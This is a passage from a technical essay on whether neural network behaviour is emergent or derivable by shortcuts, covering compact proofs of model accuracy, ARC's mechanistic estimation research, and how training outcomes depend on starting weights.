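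They compare this kind of check to a game. Alice is blind and has two marbles that feel identical, and Bob says that they differ in colour. Alice hides the marbles behind her back, either swaps them or doesn't, and asks Bob which is which. If he were guessing, the chance of being right 20 times in a row would be about one in a million, so 20 correct answers give Alice strong evidence that the colours differ. The MIP* = RE theorem, from 2021, shows that a similar exchange can establish that a program stops. Alice questions two or more powerful partners who share entangled quantum particles but cannot communicate. Her part takes no longer if the program runs for a billion years.

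Murialdo and colleagues then imagine a robot that carries out Alice's check and acts on the result. They argue that the robot's behaviour depends on its hardware, its software and a third thing, the fact that the program stops. Nobody could derive this fact inside the universe, so they regard its influence as strong emergence. They give six conditions that would together be sufficient:

1. The question fits inside the universe.
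2. It has an objective answer.
3. Nobody can derive the answer from the bottom up inside the universe.
4. Evidence for the answer can fit inside the universe.
5. Knowing the answer can have physical effects.
6. The answer and the evidence are discoverable from inside the universe.

They argue that the first five can be met and that the sixth is plausible.

The argument does not establish strong emergence in Chalmers's sense. Murialdo and colleagues call something strongly emergent if nobody could predict it with any finite amount of computing power available in the universe. They accept that the answer is probably "logically entailed from the bottom up", so Chalmers would still count it as deducible in principle. Fritzman's argument had the same weakness.

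The third proposed influence on the robot doesn't exist either. Murialdo and colleagues describe two hypothetical universes that differ only in whether the program stops. They think the check succeeds in one and fails in the other, even though the robot receives exactly the same messages in both. But the check is a finite calculation on the messages and the robot's coin flips, so if these are the same, the result must be the same. The result follows from the robot's parts in the ordinary way. Whether the program stops affects which answers Alice's partners could reliably give, but it has no separate effect on the robot.

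The sixth condition raises a further problem, because the partners need some way of finding the right answers. If the partners work out the answers from their own parts, somebody inside the universe has derived them from the bottom up, which contradicts the third condition. If they have some other source, they already possess a strongly emergent power, and the argument assumes what it was meant to prove. Murialdo and colleagues suggest a property called "O" that might let a sufficiently complex person or machine know such answers directly, perhaps through recurring dreams. They admit there is no evidence that anything has it.

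### A run with a fixed window

Undecidability requires unlimited memory, which no real model has. Suppose a model has 50,000 possible tokens, always picks the most probable one, and takes only the last 1,000 tokens, its window, as input. Once the window is full, its contents determine the next token, and so the next window. There are about 10 to the power of 4,699 possible windows, so a run with more steps than that must repeat one. From then on it cycles forever, as the small network does through its three steps.

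We can therefore decide in principle whether the model will ever produce the token that ends its text, by running it until it either produces that token or repeats a window. We don't have to store all the earlier windows, because we can run two copies, one twice as fast as the other, and compare their windows after each step of the slower copy. If the run has entered a cycle, the faster copy will eventually catch up with the slower one and their windows will match.

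In the worst case, this method is useless, because going through all the windows at a billion tokens per second would take about 10^4690 seconds, and the universe is less than 10^18 seconds old. But a run can start repeating early. If the windows after 2,000 and 2,060 tokens are identical, the text repeats every 60 tokens from then on. A short simulation and a division then give the trillionth token, so by Bedau's test it is no more weakly emergent than a glider's position far in the future.

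Random sampling changes the calculation, because the same window can then lead to different tokens. If a program generates the random numbers by a formula, the description must include the generator's internal state. A generator with 64 bits of memory multiplies the number of possible states by about 10^19, and the run must still repeat eventually. With truly random draws, it need not repeat. An agent that saves files has the disk as extra memory, so its window can repeat while the files keep changing. If it also reads web pages or messages from people, the run depends on their content too, and the weights and the starting prompt no longer determine it.

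## Shortcuts to behaviour over many inputs

For a property of a network's behaviour over all inputs, simulation means running the network on every input and looking at the outputs. A shortcut is any derivation that takes much less work than all those runs, and the property can be derived "only by simulation" if no shortcut exists. When there are too many inputs to run, people usually run a random sample instead, so we can also ask whether a derivation does better than a sample that takes the same amount of work.

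The two-input network has a larger version with n inputs, each on or off. Let s be the number of inputs that are on:

s = x1 + x2 + … + xn

y = ReLU(s) + the sum over k = 1 to n − 1 of 2·(−1)^k·ReLU(s − k)

For n = 2, this is the same network as before. In general, it has n hidden neurons, all the weights from the inputs are 1, and the output weights are 1, −2, 2, −2 and so on. Each time s increases by 1, another neuron becomes active and reverses the direction of y, so y alternates between 0 and 1. With three inputs on, for example, y = 3 − 2·2 + 2·1 = 1. The output is therefore 1 if an odd number of inputs are on and 0 if an even number are, which is called the parity of the inputs.

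Suppose n = 20 and we want to prove that the network gets the parity right for every input. Brute force takes 2^20 = 1,048,576 forward passes. But every hidden neuron receives only s, regardless of which inputs are on, and s has just 21 possible values. After checking that the 400 weights from the inputs are all 1, we need only 21 calculations. The derivation is exact and certain, as Bedau requires, so this property of the network is resultant rather than weakly emergent.

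Trained weights are rarely this exact. Suppose training had brought each of the 400 weights only to within 0.001 of 1. With all inputs on, each neuron's sum could be off by 20 × 0.001 = 0.02. The absolute values of the output weights add up to 1 + 19 × 2 = 39, so y could be off by 39 × 0.02 = 0.78. An output that should be 1 might be 0.22, and we could no longer prove that rounding y gives the right answer. In practice the errors would probably mostly cancel. If they were independent, y would typically be off by only about 0.02. But a proof that assumes only that no error exceeds 0.001 has to allow for the worst combination.

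### Compact proofs about trained transformers

Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, were the first to measure how much work such proofs can save on trained transformers. They trained 151 one-layer models from different random starting weights, each with one attention head and no MLP. Each model read four integers from 0 to 63 and had to output the largest, a task known as Max-of-4. There are 64^4 = 16,777,216 possible inputs, few enough to run them all. The models' average accuracy was 0.9992.

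They then devised 102 proof strategies. Each is a program that reads a model's weights and returns a number, together with a general argument that the accuracy of any such model is at least that number. A program that always returns 0 would be valid but would tell us nothing about the model's accuracy. The length of the proof is roughly the number of arithmetic operations the program performs.

| Proof strategy | Operations | Guaranteed accuracy | Unexplained dimensions |
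|---|---|---|---|
| Brute force | 2^47 | 0.9992 | 2^30 |
| Cubic | 2^25 | 0.9531 | 2^14 |
| Sub-cubic | 2^21 | 0.702 | 2^13 |
| Sub-cubic, without the averaging trick | 2^21 | 0.349 | 2^13 |

The guarantees are averages over the 151 models. "Cubic" means that the work grows with the cube of the number of possible tokens, which is 64 here. The cubic proof takes about four million times fewer operations than brute force and still guarantees an accuracy of about 95%.

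The shorter proofs rely on knowing how the models work. The attention head attends more to larger numbers and copies whatever it attends to. Raising a number by 1 multiplies the attention it receives by about 3.4. Given 50, 49, 20 and 10, a typical model therefore gives about 77% of its attention to the 50 and nearly all the rest to the 49.

The cubic proof needs only part of this knowledge. Attention averages the contributions of the numbers in the input, so a mixture of wrong numbers cannot push the model further toward a wrong answer than the worst of them would alone. To prove that the model is right on (50, 20, 30, 10), the program only has to check simpler inputs made of the largest number, the last number and at most one other, such as (50, 20, 20, 10) and (50, 30, 30, 10). The proof treats the last number separately because the model gives its answer at that position. Many full inputs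 share the same simpler inputs, and the program can calculate each number's contribution once and reuse it.

The sub-cubic proofs don't check every combination of three numbers. Attention depends mainly on the size of the number attended to, so the program can treat all numbers well below the largest as a group and assume that the input contains the most misleading of them. This reduces computation but counts the model as wrong on some inputs it gets right.

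Some of that loss is avoidable. Suppose the margin by which a model is right is f + g, where both parts depend on the same token. For one token f is 10 and g averages 0, and for another f is 0 and g averages 10. Other factors can move g up or down by 1, so the margin is never below 9. Adding the lowest value of f to the lowest value of g gives 0 + (−1) = −1, which is too low because the two values come from different tokens. The averaging trick adds each token's average g to f before taking the minimum. This gives 10 for both tokens, and subtracting 1 for the remaining variation gives the correct 9. In the sub-cubic proofs, this trick doubled the guaranteed accuracy.

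### Unexplained dimensions and structureless error

The last column of the table, "unexplained dimensions", counts the numbers someone would still need to describe the model's behaviour completely, given the structure the proof relies on. Brute force relies on no structure, so it needs 64 output scores for each of the 64^4 inputs, or 2^30 numbers. For the 20-input parity network, knowing that the output depends only on s would reduce the count from 1,048,576 to 21.

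Across the strategies, shorter proofs tended to leave fewer dimensions unexplained. Gross and colleagues also did not fully understand the parts of the proofs that they could not shorten. For example, they knew that the models copy the number they attend to, but not how the weights do this, and they could bound the copying only by multiplying the matrices in full.

Attention has a much shorter description. A table of how strongly each of the 64 numbers attends to every number, including itself, has 4,096 entries, but one pattern, in which attention depends only on the size of the number attended to, is about 620 times as strong as the next. The rest looks like noise. Models in which this pattern was more dominant tended to get better guarantees from proofs of the same length, which suggests that guarantees are better when the explanation fits the model better.

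The noise causes the same trouble as the errors in the parity network. The table is a product of several weight matrices, each of which also consists of one main pattern and some noise. When the researchers simplified every matrix separately and allowed for the errors combining in the worst possible way, their upper bound on the total error was orders of magnitude larger than the real error, so the proof guaranteed almost nothing.

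Gross and colleagues suspect that in many networks there is no short explanation of why such errors do not build up. If they are right, a network could have high accuracy that follows from its weights but has no short proof. Such accuracy would be a good candidate for weak emergence, though here too, failing to find a shortcut would not show that none exists.

Whether a model's accuracy is weakly emergent depends on how exact a figure we want. An accuracy of at least 95% can be proved with a derivation far shorter than simulation, but the exact figure of 0.9992 was found in the study only by brute force. The proven bound of 0.9531 allows almost 787,000 wrong answers, while the average model gives about 13,000. A random sample would give a much closer figure, since a model that is right on 9,992 of 10,000 random inputs almost certainly has an accuracy above 99.8%. But a sample doesn't prove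 this, and it could easily miss a failure that occurs on only a handful of inputs.

### Proofs about addition and permutations

Max-of-4 models have no MLP, the part of a transformer that does most of the non-linear calculation. *Modular addition without black-boxes* (Yip, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) studies the MLP in small transformers that add numbers modulo 59, as on a clock with 59 hours, so 40 + 30 gives 11. Earlier researchers had found that these models represent numbers as points on circles, but had checked what the MLP does only by running it on every input.

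Yip and colleagues found that the MLP approximates an integral, the area under a curve. Each neuron contributes one thin rectangle, and the total area of the rectangles is close to the integral. For a possible answer c to the sum a + b, the integral is proportional to cos(k(a + b − c)), where k is a number the model learned in training. The cosine is largest when c is the correct answer.

This explanation leads to a shortcut because mathematicians know how to bound the error from approximating a curve with rectangles. The bound depends on the steepness of the curve and the widths of the rectangles, which come straight from the weights. Yip and colleagues could therefore bound the error for all inputs without running the network on all 3,481 pairs of numbers. The work grows only in proportion to the number of weights. A proof of this kind can hardly be much shorter, since it has to use each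 weight at least once.

In *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* (2024), Wu, Jaburi and colleagues used proofs to choose between explanations of how networks combine permutations, which are ways of reordering a set of objects. Five objects have 120 permutations, so there are 14,400 pairs to combine. Two earlier teams had published conflicting accounts of the algorithm. Wu and colleagues could not derive any useful guarantee of accuracy from either account.

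They then found a symmetry that both teams had missed. For permutations x and y and a possible answer z, the network's score depends almost entirely on one combination of the three, much as the parity network's output depends only on s. Their proof program builds an idealised network with exactly this symmetry, calculates how much its correct answers outscore the wrong ones, and then bounds how far the real network can differ from it. For 45% of the trained networks, the program guaranteed an accuracy of at least 95%. It ran three times as fast as brute force, a far smaller speedup than for Max-of-4.

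A false explanation cannot produce a false guarantee here, because the program must return a valid lower limit whatever explanation it receives. If the idealised network is a poor match, the guarantee is simply weak. This is a stricter test than asking whether a circuit reproduces the right outputs, which Méloux and colleagues found that 85 circuits in one tiny network could do. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *Evaluating Explanations*, compared four interpretability methods using criteria from the philosophy of science and judged compact proofs a promising approach, partly because they meet many of the criteria. (Jaburi also worked on the permutation networks.)

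All of these networks are far smaller than a language model. *Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* (2026) outlines how one could, in principle, build a compact proof for a larger model from the features of a crosscoder, a tool that learns a shared set of features for several layers. The proof would treat the features separately, which introduces an error wherever two of them affect the same neuron. In the two-input network, each input alone leaves h2 at 0, but both together give 1, so adding their separate effects would be wrong by 1.

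Errors from earlier layers also carry over. At each layer, the proof multiplies them by the largest factor by which that layer could magnify a small difference. If every layer could double an error, 36 layers could magnify it about 69 billion times. A useful guarantee for a deep model would need some reason why errors do not grow this way.

### The matching sampling principle

Gross and colleagues suggest replacing worst-case proofs with estimates of typical behaviour. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), which funded their project, is developing this idea. ARC aims to estimate how often a model would do something catastrophic, including things too rare to show up in tests.

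Alignment Research Center's *Competing with sampling* gives an example in which understanding a model's structure reduces the number of samples needed. Suppose an output is catastrophic only if three conditions hold, each with a probability of one in a million. If we understand the model well enough to know that the conditions are independent, we can multiply their probabilities to get a 10^−18 probability of catastrophe. Estimating the three probabilities separately takes roughly three million samples, whereas estimating the probability of catastrophe by direct sampling would take about 10^18.

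ARC's central conjecture, the matching sampling principle, is that understanding a network's structure is always enough to do at least as well as sampling. To state it, let M be an architecture and θ its weights. The input has two parts, a context c and a remainder x, both of which are random. E_x is the average over x, and Var_x is the variance, the average squared distance from that average. The principle holds that for every M there is an estimator G, and for all weights θ there is an explanation π not much longer than θ itself, such that for every ε > 0:

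1. G(θ, π, c, ε) takes at most about 1/ε² times as long as one forward pass.
2. E_c[(G(θ, π, c, ε) − E_x[M_θ(c, x)])²] ≤ ε² · E_c[Var_x(M_θ(c, x))].
3. G is mechanistic.

If ε = 0.01, the estimator may use as much time as about 10,000 forward passes. Its average squared error must be no larger than the error from using that time to run 10,000 random inputs and average the outputs. The random context prevents π from simply containing the average output, because there are too many possible questions for π to list all the answers.

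The third condition matters most, because without it G could just take a random sample and the principle would be trivially true. Yet "mechanistic" has no formal definition. The Alignment Research Center explains it loosely as deducing the average from the network's structure instead of generalising from examples. *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (2026), by one of the center's researchers, gives the working rule that an estimator must never assume that unobserved behaviour resembles observed behaviour.

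The same essay applies the rule to whole numbers. Suppose we want to know whether numbers up to 2^30 more often have an even or an odd number of prime factors. Score each number +1 if it has an even number of prime factors and −1 if it has an odd number. If 1,000 numbers chosen at random have a total score of 40, sampling would estimate the average score as 40/1,000 = 0.04. A mechanistic estimator might instead assume that the scores average 0 and are unrelated to one another. It would then count every unchecked score as 0 and estimate the average as 40/2^30, or about 0.00000004. The estimator may choose at random which numbers to check, as long as it does not treat them as typical of the others.

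Such assumptions can be badly wrong. ARC is betting that whenever they are, there is a structural reason that could be given to the estimator in a short explanation. Suppose a simple calculation suggests that a circuit of logic gates with 100 inputs outputs 1 half the time, but the true figure is 49%. Sampling can detect the difference with about 10,000 runs. The reason may be that only the first ten inputs matter and, by chance, the output is 1 for 49% of their 1,024 combinations. Then π needs to include only the fact that the other 90 inputs are irrelevant, and G can check all 1,024 cases.

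With time for just 512 runs, G would have to assume that the unchecked combinations are evenly split, and it would do only somewhat better than sampling. This is why ARC conjectures only that understanding can always match sampling, though it expects understanding to do much better on networks with a lot of structure. The conjecture is still bold, because it implies that someone with the right explanations could estimate how often one chess-playing network beats another without having them play.

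### Estimating an average layer by layer

ARC's main result so far concerns MLPs with random, untrained weights. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that uses a particular network's weights to estimate its average output without running it on any inputs. The average is over random inputs drawn from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1.

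The two-input network is small enough to do this by hand. Suppose x1 and x2 are independent numbers from this distribution instead of being on or off. Their sum is normal with mean 0 and variance 2. If a neuron's sum is normal with mean μ and standard deviation σ, its average activation after ReLU is

σ·φ(μ/σ) + μ·Φ(μ/σ)

where φ is the height of the standard bell curve at a point and Φ is the area to the left of it. For h1, μ = 0 and σ = √2, which gives 0.564. For h2, the bias makes μ = −1, which gives 0.200. The average of y is therefore 0.564 − 2 × 0.200, or about 0.165. With one hidden layer this method is exact.

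A second hidden layer makes it approximate, because activations after ReLU are no longer normal. They are never negative, for example. But a neuron in a wide network adds up hundreds of them, and the sum of many weakly related quantities is usually close to normal. The simplest versions of the method treat it as exactly normal. One of these, covariance propagation, tracks the mean of every neuron and the covariance of every pair, which measures how far two neurons tend to rise and fall together:

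1. Start with the inputs, which have mean 0, variance 1 and no covariance.
2. Use the weights to work out the means, variances and covariances of the next layer's sums. This step introduces no new error.
3. Treat each sum as normal and calculate its mean and variance after ReLU. For each pair of neurons, multiply the covariance by the probability that the first neuron's sum is positive and by the same probability for the second.
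4. Repeat for each layer. The means at the last layer are the estimate.

For example, if two sums have a covariance of 0.1 and each is positive half the time, their covariance after ReLU is about 0.1 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.025.

Means and covariances are the first two orders of a series of statistics called cumulants. Third-order cumulants measure relations among three neurons at once and how lopsided each neuron's distribution is. For a normal distribution, all cumulants from the third order up are zero, so tracking them corrects the assumption that the sums are normal. The full method, cumulant propagation, tracks cumulants up to a chosen order K. The squared error shrinks in proportion to 1/n^K as the width n grows, but the amount of computation grows quickly with K, since a layer of 256 neurons has 32,640 pairs and more than 2.7 million triples.

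Cumulant propagation tracks some of the dependence between neurons, whereas the failed formula for the Game of Life treated cells as independent. The method works on wide random networks because the dependence it leaves out is small.

Wu and colleagues proved that sampling takes time proportional to n²/ε² to reach a squared error of about ε², while their best method takes time proportional to n/ε², a speedup proportional to n. The theorem covers networks of fixed depth with polynomial activation functions, which excludes ReLU, and it requires ε² to be at most about 1/n².

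Tests of the method used ReLU networks with 256 neurons per layer and about 17 billion samples per network to find the correct averages. With four hidden layers, some versions needed less than a hundredth of the operations that sampling needed for the same error. With two hidden layers, the advantage was about a thousandfold. With eight, the method did worse than sampling once it tracked fourth-order cumulants. The method's error grows with depth, unlike that of sampling.

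The results for rare events matter more for safety. The researchers changed the last step so that the network would output 1 only when a value exceeded 3, then estimated how often this happened. The method estimated probabilities of around one in 570,000 with a typical error of less than 30%, using about as much compute as running 5,700 samples. That many samples would usually contain no such event.

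These savings are in arithmetic operations. The Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* acknowledges that the method often takes longer to run than sampling, because nobody has seriously optimised it for the hardware.

By Bedau's standard, the estimates avoid simulation and can be very accurate, but they do not follow with certainty from the weights. Even the theorem bounds the error only on average over random networks, so the estimate for a particular network could be far off. By contrast, a compact proof guarantees a lower bound on a model's accuracy, but that bound may be far below the actual accuracy.

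### From random to trained networks

The same method can fail on trained networks because training can create relations among many neurons at once. Let x1 and x2 be independent, each equal to 1 half the time and 0 otherwise, and let y be 1 when exactly one of them is 1 and 0 otherwise. Any two of the three are independent, so all their covariances are zero, but any two determine the third. A later neuron that computes ReLU(x1 + x2 + y − 2) is never active, because the three can never all be 1. Means and covariances alone cannot distinguish this case from one in which all three are independent and the neuron is active one time in eight.

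A third-order cumulant would reveal this relation, but training might create a relation among 20 neurons. There are more than 10^29 ways to choose 20 neurons from 256, so an estimator could not track every possible group. The Alignment Research Center hopes to give the estimator advice about which relations matter, and to update that advice at every training step.

Work on trained networks is much less advanced. In 2025, ARC reported substantial but incomplete progress on networks with one very wide hidden layer, where only the weights after that layer are trained. *AlgZoo* (Hilton, 2026) presents a collection of trained models with between 8 and 1,408 weights. The largest model that ARC believed it more or less fully understood had 32 weights. Despite substantial effort, ARC had not reached that level of understanding for a 432-weight model trained to find the position of the second-largest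 of ten numbers. Hilton wrote that merely matching sampling on most of the larger models would be "a major research breakthrough".

Much of ARC's later work in 2026 was still on random problems. *Mechanistic estimation for expectations of random products* (Hilton, Robinson and colleagues, 2026) extended mechanistic estimation to several of these, including how often a random logical formula is true, but none had learned parameters. *Announcing the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge* (Hilton, Christiano and Wu, 2026) offered at least $100,000 in prizes for better estimates, again for random MLPs. In June, the Mike's-Eye View essay said that ARC did not fully understand any non-trivial problem in which an estimator has to use structure, and that continued failure to find good toy examples would be a "huge red flag".

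ARC has also tried to replace the informal word "mechanistic" with an exact criterion. The squared error of sampling is proportional to 1/N after N runs, so its sum over all N grows without limit. ARC conjectured that some mechanistic estimator always does slightly better, so that its squared errors over all budgets have a finite sum. Researchers could then have looked for estimators with this property, which can be defined without informal terms. In December 2026, Hilton, Brownlie and colleagues reported in *On cumulative squared error for mechanistic estimators* that an internal OpenAI model had disproved a version of the conjecture, and that they had verified the counterexample with the proof checker Lean. The main version is very likely false too.

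The counterexample does not refute the matching sampling principle, which requires only that an estimator do as well as sampling, though Hilton and colleagues consider it a small piece of evidence against the principle. It also leaves the principle without an exact statement, and nobody can prove or refute the principle until someone defines "mechanistic".

The finished weights may also not always be enough to find a shortcut. Most cryptographers believe that any program can be obfuscated so that no efficient analysis of the result reveals more than its inputs and outputs do. If someone disguised a network's weights in this way, it would be infeasible to work out the network's structure from the weights alone, even though they determine everything it does. Ordinary training is not designed to disguise anything, but ARC wants a method that would work even in the worst case, so it plans to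 watch the training process and record each piece of structure as it forms.

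## Deducing the trained network from its training

Every derivation so far has started from the finished weights. Training is a long calculation that produces them from the architecture, the training data, the learning rule and the starting weights, so one can also ask whether a shorter calculation could derive the finished weights from the same inputs.

In its simplest form, the learning rule is

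new weights = old weights − η × gradient

The gradient measures how steeply the error rises as each weight increases, and η, the learning rate, sets the size of the step. Anyone who knows the starting weights and the examples for each step can calculate every update in turn until training ends. The finished weights are therefore deducible in principle, as long as the micro facts include any random draws and how the chip rounds numbers. But carrying out all these updates is the same as training the network. A shortcut would have to reach the finished weights, or some fact about them, with much less work.

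There may be no quicker way to find a network's weights than to train it, even if there is a shortcut to predicting its behaviour. Gross and colleagues trained their Max-of-4 models, and nobody knows a faster way to get those exact weights. But given the weights, a fairly short proof guarantees an average accuracy of about 95%.

The opposite can also happen. Take a network that applies the rule of the Game of Life to one cell. Let s be twice the number of living neighbours, plus 1 if the cell itself is alive. A dead cell with three living neighbours has s = 6, and a living cell with two or three has s = 5 or 7. The cell should be alive at the next step in exactly these cases, and four ReLU neurons can calculate this:

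y = ReLU(s − 4) − ReLU(s − 5) − ReLU(s − 7) + ReLU(s − 8)

If training starts from these weights and uses correct examples of the rule, the error is zero, so the gradient is zero and the weights never change. We can therefore deduce the result of a million training steps without running them. But when we feed the network's outputs back in as inputs, it runs the Game of Life, and nobody knows a shortcut for working out the fate of the R pentomino.

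### Short code and millions of weights

In *What does it mean to understand a neural network?*, Lillicrap and Kording (2019) point out that fewer than 100 lines of code can define a network that learns to recognise objects. Researchers understand this code well enough to teach it and to invent useful variations. The trained network has millions of weights, and Lillicrap and Kording know nobody who feels they understand how it works. They argue that there may be no comparably short description of the trained network.

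Lillicrap and Kording's argument depends on how far a skill can be compressed. There are 255,168 possible games of tic-tac-toe, but a player who follows three rules will never lose. Nobody knows a similarly short list for Go, and a player who learned the few most important rules would still be missing a great deal. Recognising everyday objects takes a lot of arbitrary knowledge, such as that balloons are made of rubber or foil and that clowns often hold them. These facts don't follow from any simple principle, so a network has to store them. They report that engineers could not readily compress networks trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, below about 100,000 adjustable numbers, and that people could not understand even the compressed networks.

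A network with a short description can still require a long derivation. AlphaGo Zero, a Go program from 2017, learned only by playing against itself. Its training code, the rules of Go, the random seed and the details of the chip's arithmetic determine every weight, and together take up far less space than the weights. The trained network therefore has a short description, but deriving the weights from it takes the entire training run. Lillicrap and Kording instead want an "intermediate language" in which programmers could write a powerful network without training it.

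Researchers have since found descriptions of this kind for a few small tasks. For example, Yip and colleagues explained modular addition well enough that a programmer could use their explanation to choose working weights by hand. In language models, features and circuits are the main candidates for an intermediate language, but they still leave much of the computation unexplained. Lillicrap and Kording's pessimism has so far held for large networks. The two accept that someone may yet find a meaningful description, and suggest that researchers could also look for a proof that none exists.

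### Sensitivity to the starting weights

In *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?*, the philosopher Vladimír Havlík argues that the abilities of language models are emergent because neural networks are non-linear and highly sensitive to small changes. He sees no way to derive a model's abilities analytically from the behaviour of its individual neurons or from its training data. He applies Bedau's phrase "underivability except by simulation" to training, but prefers "realisation" to "simulation" because the only way to find out what training will produce is to train the network.

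Non-linearity alone does not prevent deduction. The 20-input parity network is non-linear, but there is a short proof that it is always right.

Summers and Dinneen (2021) give evidence for sensitivity in *Nondeterminism and Instability in Neural Network Optimization*. They trained a 14-layer network to sort small photographs into ten categories. Then they trained it again the same way, except that they changed one starting weight by the smallest amount the computer could represent, such as from −0.0066514308 to −0.0066514313. After three passes through the training data, one network was right on 41% of test images and the other on 31%. By the end, both were right on about 90%, but not on all the same images. Over 100 runs, each with a tiny change of this kind, pairs of networks disagreed on 10.6% of the images. When the researchers drew all the starting weights afresh, pairs disagreed on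 10.7%.

Havlík cites this finding to show that a negligible change in one weight can affect the behaviour of the whole network. But the experiment changed a weight before training, and the difference grew over many thousands of updates. In the two-input network, adding 10^−10 to one of the input weights after training changes the output by at most 2 × 10^−10. Rounding every weight to compress a large trained network is a far bigger change, and it usually does little harm. Havlík accepts that a trained network with fixed weights is deterministic. The finding is therefore relevant to whether the weights follow from the training, but it gives no reason to doubt that the behaviour follows from the weights.

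Even for training, sensitivity does not prove that there is no shortcut. Suppose a rule doubles a number at every step and keeps only the part after the decimal point, so 0.7 becomes 0.4 and then 0.8. An error of 10^−10 in the starting number also doubles each time and reaches about 0.86 after 33 steps, so the prediction is worthless. But someone with the exact starting number can compute step n directly by multiplying it by 2^n and dropping the whole part. If the starting number is a fraction such as 3/101, repeated squaring gives the billionth step after a few dozen multiplications.

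Sensitivity rules out most approximate shortcuts to the exact weights. If a formula gave the weights after the first few steps with an error of 10^−10, continuing training from those weights would usually lead to a noticeably different network. *Surprising Instabilities in Training Deep Networks and a Theoretical Analysis* shows that even rounding errors in the last digit can grow during training until they affect test accuracy about as much as the random order of the examples does.

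Havlík compares this sensitivity to the "butterfly effect" in weather. Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues (2025), in *The Butterfly Effect*, tested the comparison by removing all randomness from training and changing the weights of one of two identical copies of a network at a chosen moment. Changing a single weight at the very start was enough to make the copies end up as different networks. The same change had much less effect after only 0.5% of training, and in the second half of training only very large changes mattered. Unlike in the standard picture of chaos, the distance between the two sets of weights did not grow exponentially. Summers and Dinneen had found that randomness still had nearly its full effect when they introduced it a tenth of the way through training. The two results are compatible because Summers and Dinneen's randomness continued until the end of training, while Kwok and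 colleagues made only one small change.

Some facts about the outcome barely depend on the starting weights. Jordan (2023), in *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets*, trained an image network 60,000 times with different random seeds. The average accuracy was 94.42%, with a standard deviation of 0.15 percentage points, and most of this variation came from the limited number of test images. The quarter of runs that did best on one half of the test set did 0.02% better than average on the other half. Yet the network classified one image correctly in 36.2% of runs. Anyone who has seen these runs can predict the accuracy of the next one very closely but cannot tell whether it will get that image right. They predict the accuracy from experience, as with the law of 3-3 Life, rather than deriving it from the training code.

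### Training runs with an exact solution

For some simple networks, a formula gives the state of the weights at any point in training. In *Position* (2025), Nam, Lee and colleagues review several of these. The simplest has two weights, a and b, and multiplies its input x by both:

output = a·b·x

Suppose the correct output is S·x, so training has to bring the product a·b to S. The output is linear in x, but training is non-linear, because the rate at which a changes depends on b and the other way round. If a and b start equal and training moves in very small steps, the product p = a·b after time t is

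p(t) = S / (1 + (S/p(0) − 1)·e^(−2·S·v·t))

where v is the average of x². With S = 1, v = 1 and p(0) = 0.0001, the product is about 0.01 at time 2.3, 0.50 at time 4.6 and 0.99 at time 6.9. For a third of this time almost nothing seems to happen, and then the network learns the task quickly. The reason is that small weights slow each other's growth, and larger ones speed it up.

If the network has a second input with its own pair of weights and a v of only 0.25, the product of those weights follows the same curve four times more slowly. If training stops at time 10, the first product has almost reached its target, while the second is still at 1.5% of its own. We can calculate both results without going through the training steps.

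Havlík also argues from grokking, in which a network that has memorised its training examples suddenly begins, much later, to handle new ones. He writes that such a jump cannot be "expected and calculated in advance". The formula above does not describe grokking, but it shows that gradual changes can produce an abrupt jump that anyone can calculate.

Formulas of this type can also predict some of what happens in non-linear networks. Nam and colleagues describe an experiment in which a two-layer ReLU network learned many parity tasks, some much more common in the training data than others. A linear model fitted to the first task predicted when the network would learn each later one. However, the researchers had built the correct parity functions into the linear model, and it could not predict how the ReLU neurons would compute them.

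The exact solutions depend on strong assumptions, such as uncorrelated inputs and very small starting weights. *Geometry of Semantics in Next-Token Prediction* (2025) notes that the training of even two-layer non-linear networks is generally too complicated to solve exactly.

### Predicting the algorithm

Modular addition is the main case in which researchers have derived the mechanism that training produces. Networks trained on this task place numbers on circles, which is equivalent to representing them as waves of certain frequencies, known as Fourier features. Waves are useful here because of a fact from trigonometry. If a neuron adds a wave for the first number, cos(u), to one for the second, cos(v), and squares the result, the square contains the term

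2·cos(u)·cos(v) = cos(u + v) + cos(u − v)

The first part of this is a wave for the sum. With enough neurons whose waves start at different points, the unwanted terms cancel.

*Alternating Gradient Flows* (2025) derives why training finds a solution built from waves, for two-layer networks whose neurons square their inputs. In one test, the network added numbers modulo 20, and the researchers encoded each number as a shifted copy of a pattern made of three waves with strengths 10, 5 and 2.5. As the theory predicted, the network learned the waves one at a time, strongest first, and its neurons divided into groups, one for each frequency.

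When no frequency is stronger than the others, the starting weights can determine which ones the network uses. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026) shows how, in a two-layer network, the random starting weights determine the single frequency that each neuron ends up using. The mechanism can therefore depend on the starting weights and still be predictable by a shortcut. The kind of algorithm is the same from run to run, and someone can work out the details from the starting weights without deriving the exact final value of every weight.

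These derivations came after researchers had already found the waves inside trained networks. *Probability-Signature Dynamics* (2026) objects that an earlier theory described the weights in terms of waves from the outset, and so assumed that waves were relevant to the task. The paper instead starts from statistics of the training data, finds which ones most influence the gradient, and derives the waves from those. The same method extends to other tasks, such as detecting when exactly one of two inputs is on, and could let researchers predict some of a network's structure before training it. A correct prediction for a task whose trained networks nobody had yet examined would be much stronger evidence than another explanation of modular addition.

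### Learning mechanics

Simon, Kunin and colleagues argue in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (2026) that results like these are the beginnings of a general theory, which they call learning mechanics. They expect progress to come, as in physics, from solvable special cases, limits in which systems become simpler, and laws about measurable quantities.

One of theorists' best examples concerns the learning rate, η. Suppose the error depends on a single weight w as (λ/2)·w², where λ measures how sharply the error curves. The gradient is λ·w, so each training step multiplies w by 1 − η·λ. With η = 0.1 and λ = 15, the factor is −0.5 and w shrinks towards the best value, 0. With λ = 25, the factor is −1.5, so w overshoots further at every step. The boundary is at λ = 2/η, which is 20 here. When researchers train real networks using all the data at every step, the sharpest curvature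 tends to rise to about 2/η and then stay there. Theorists can explain why it stops rising and have made accurate predictions about the path the weights then follow, but they have no quantitative explanation of why it rises in realistic networks.

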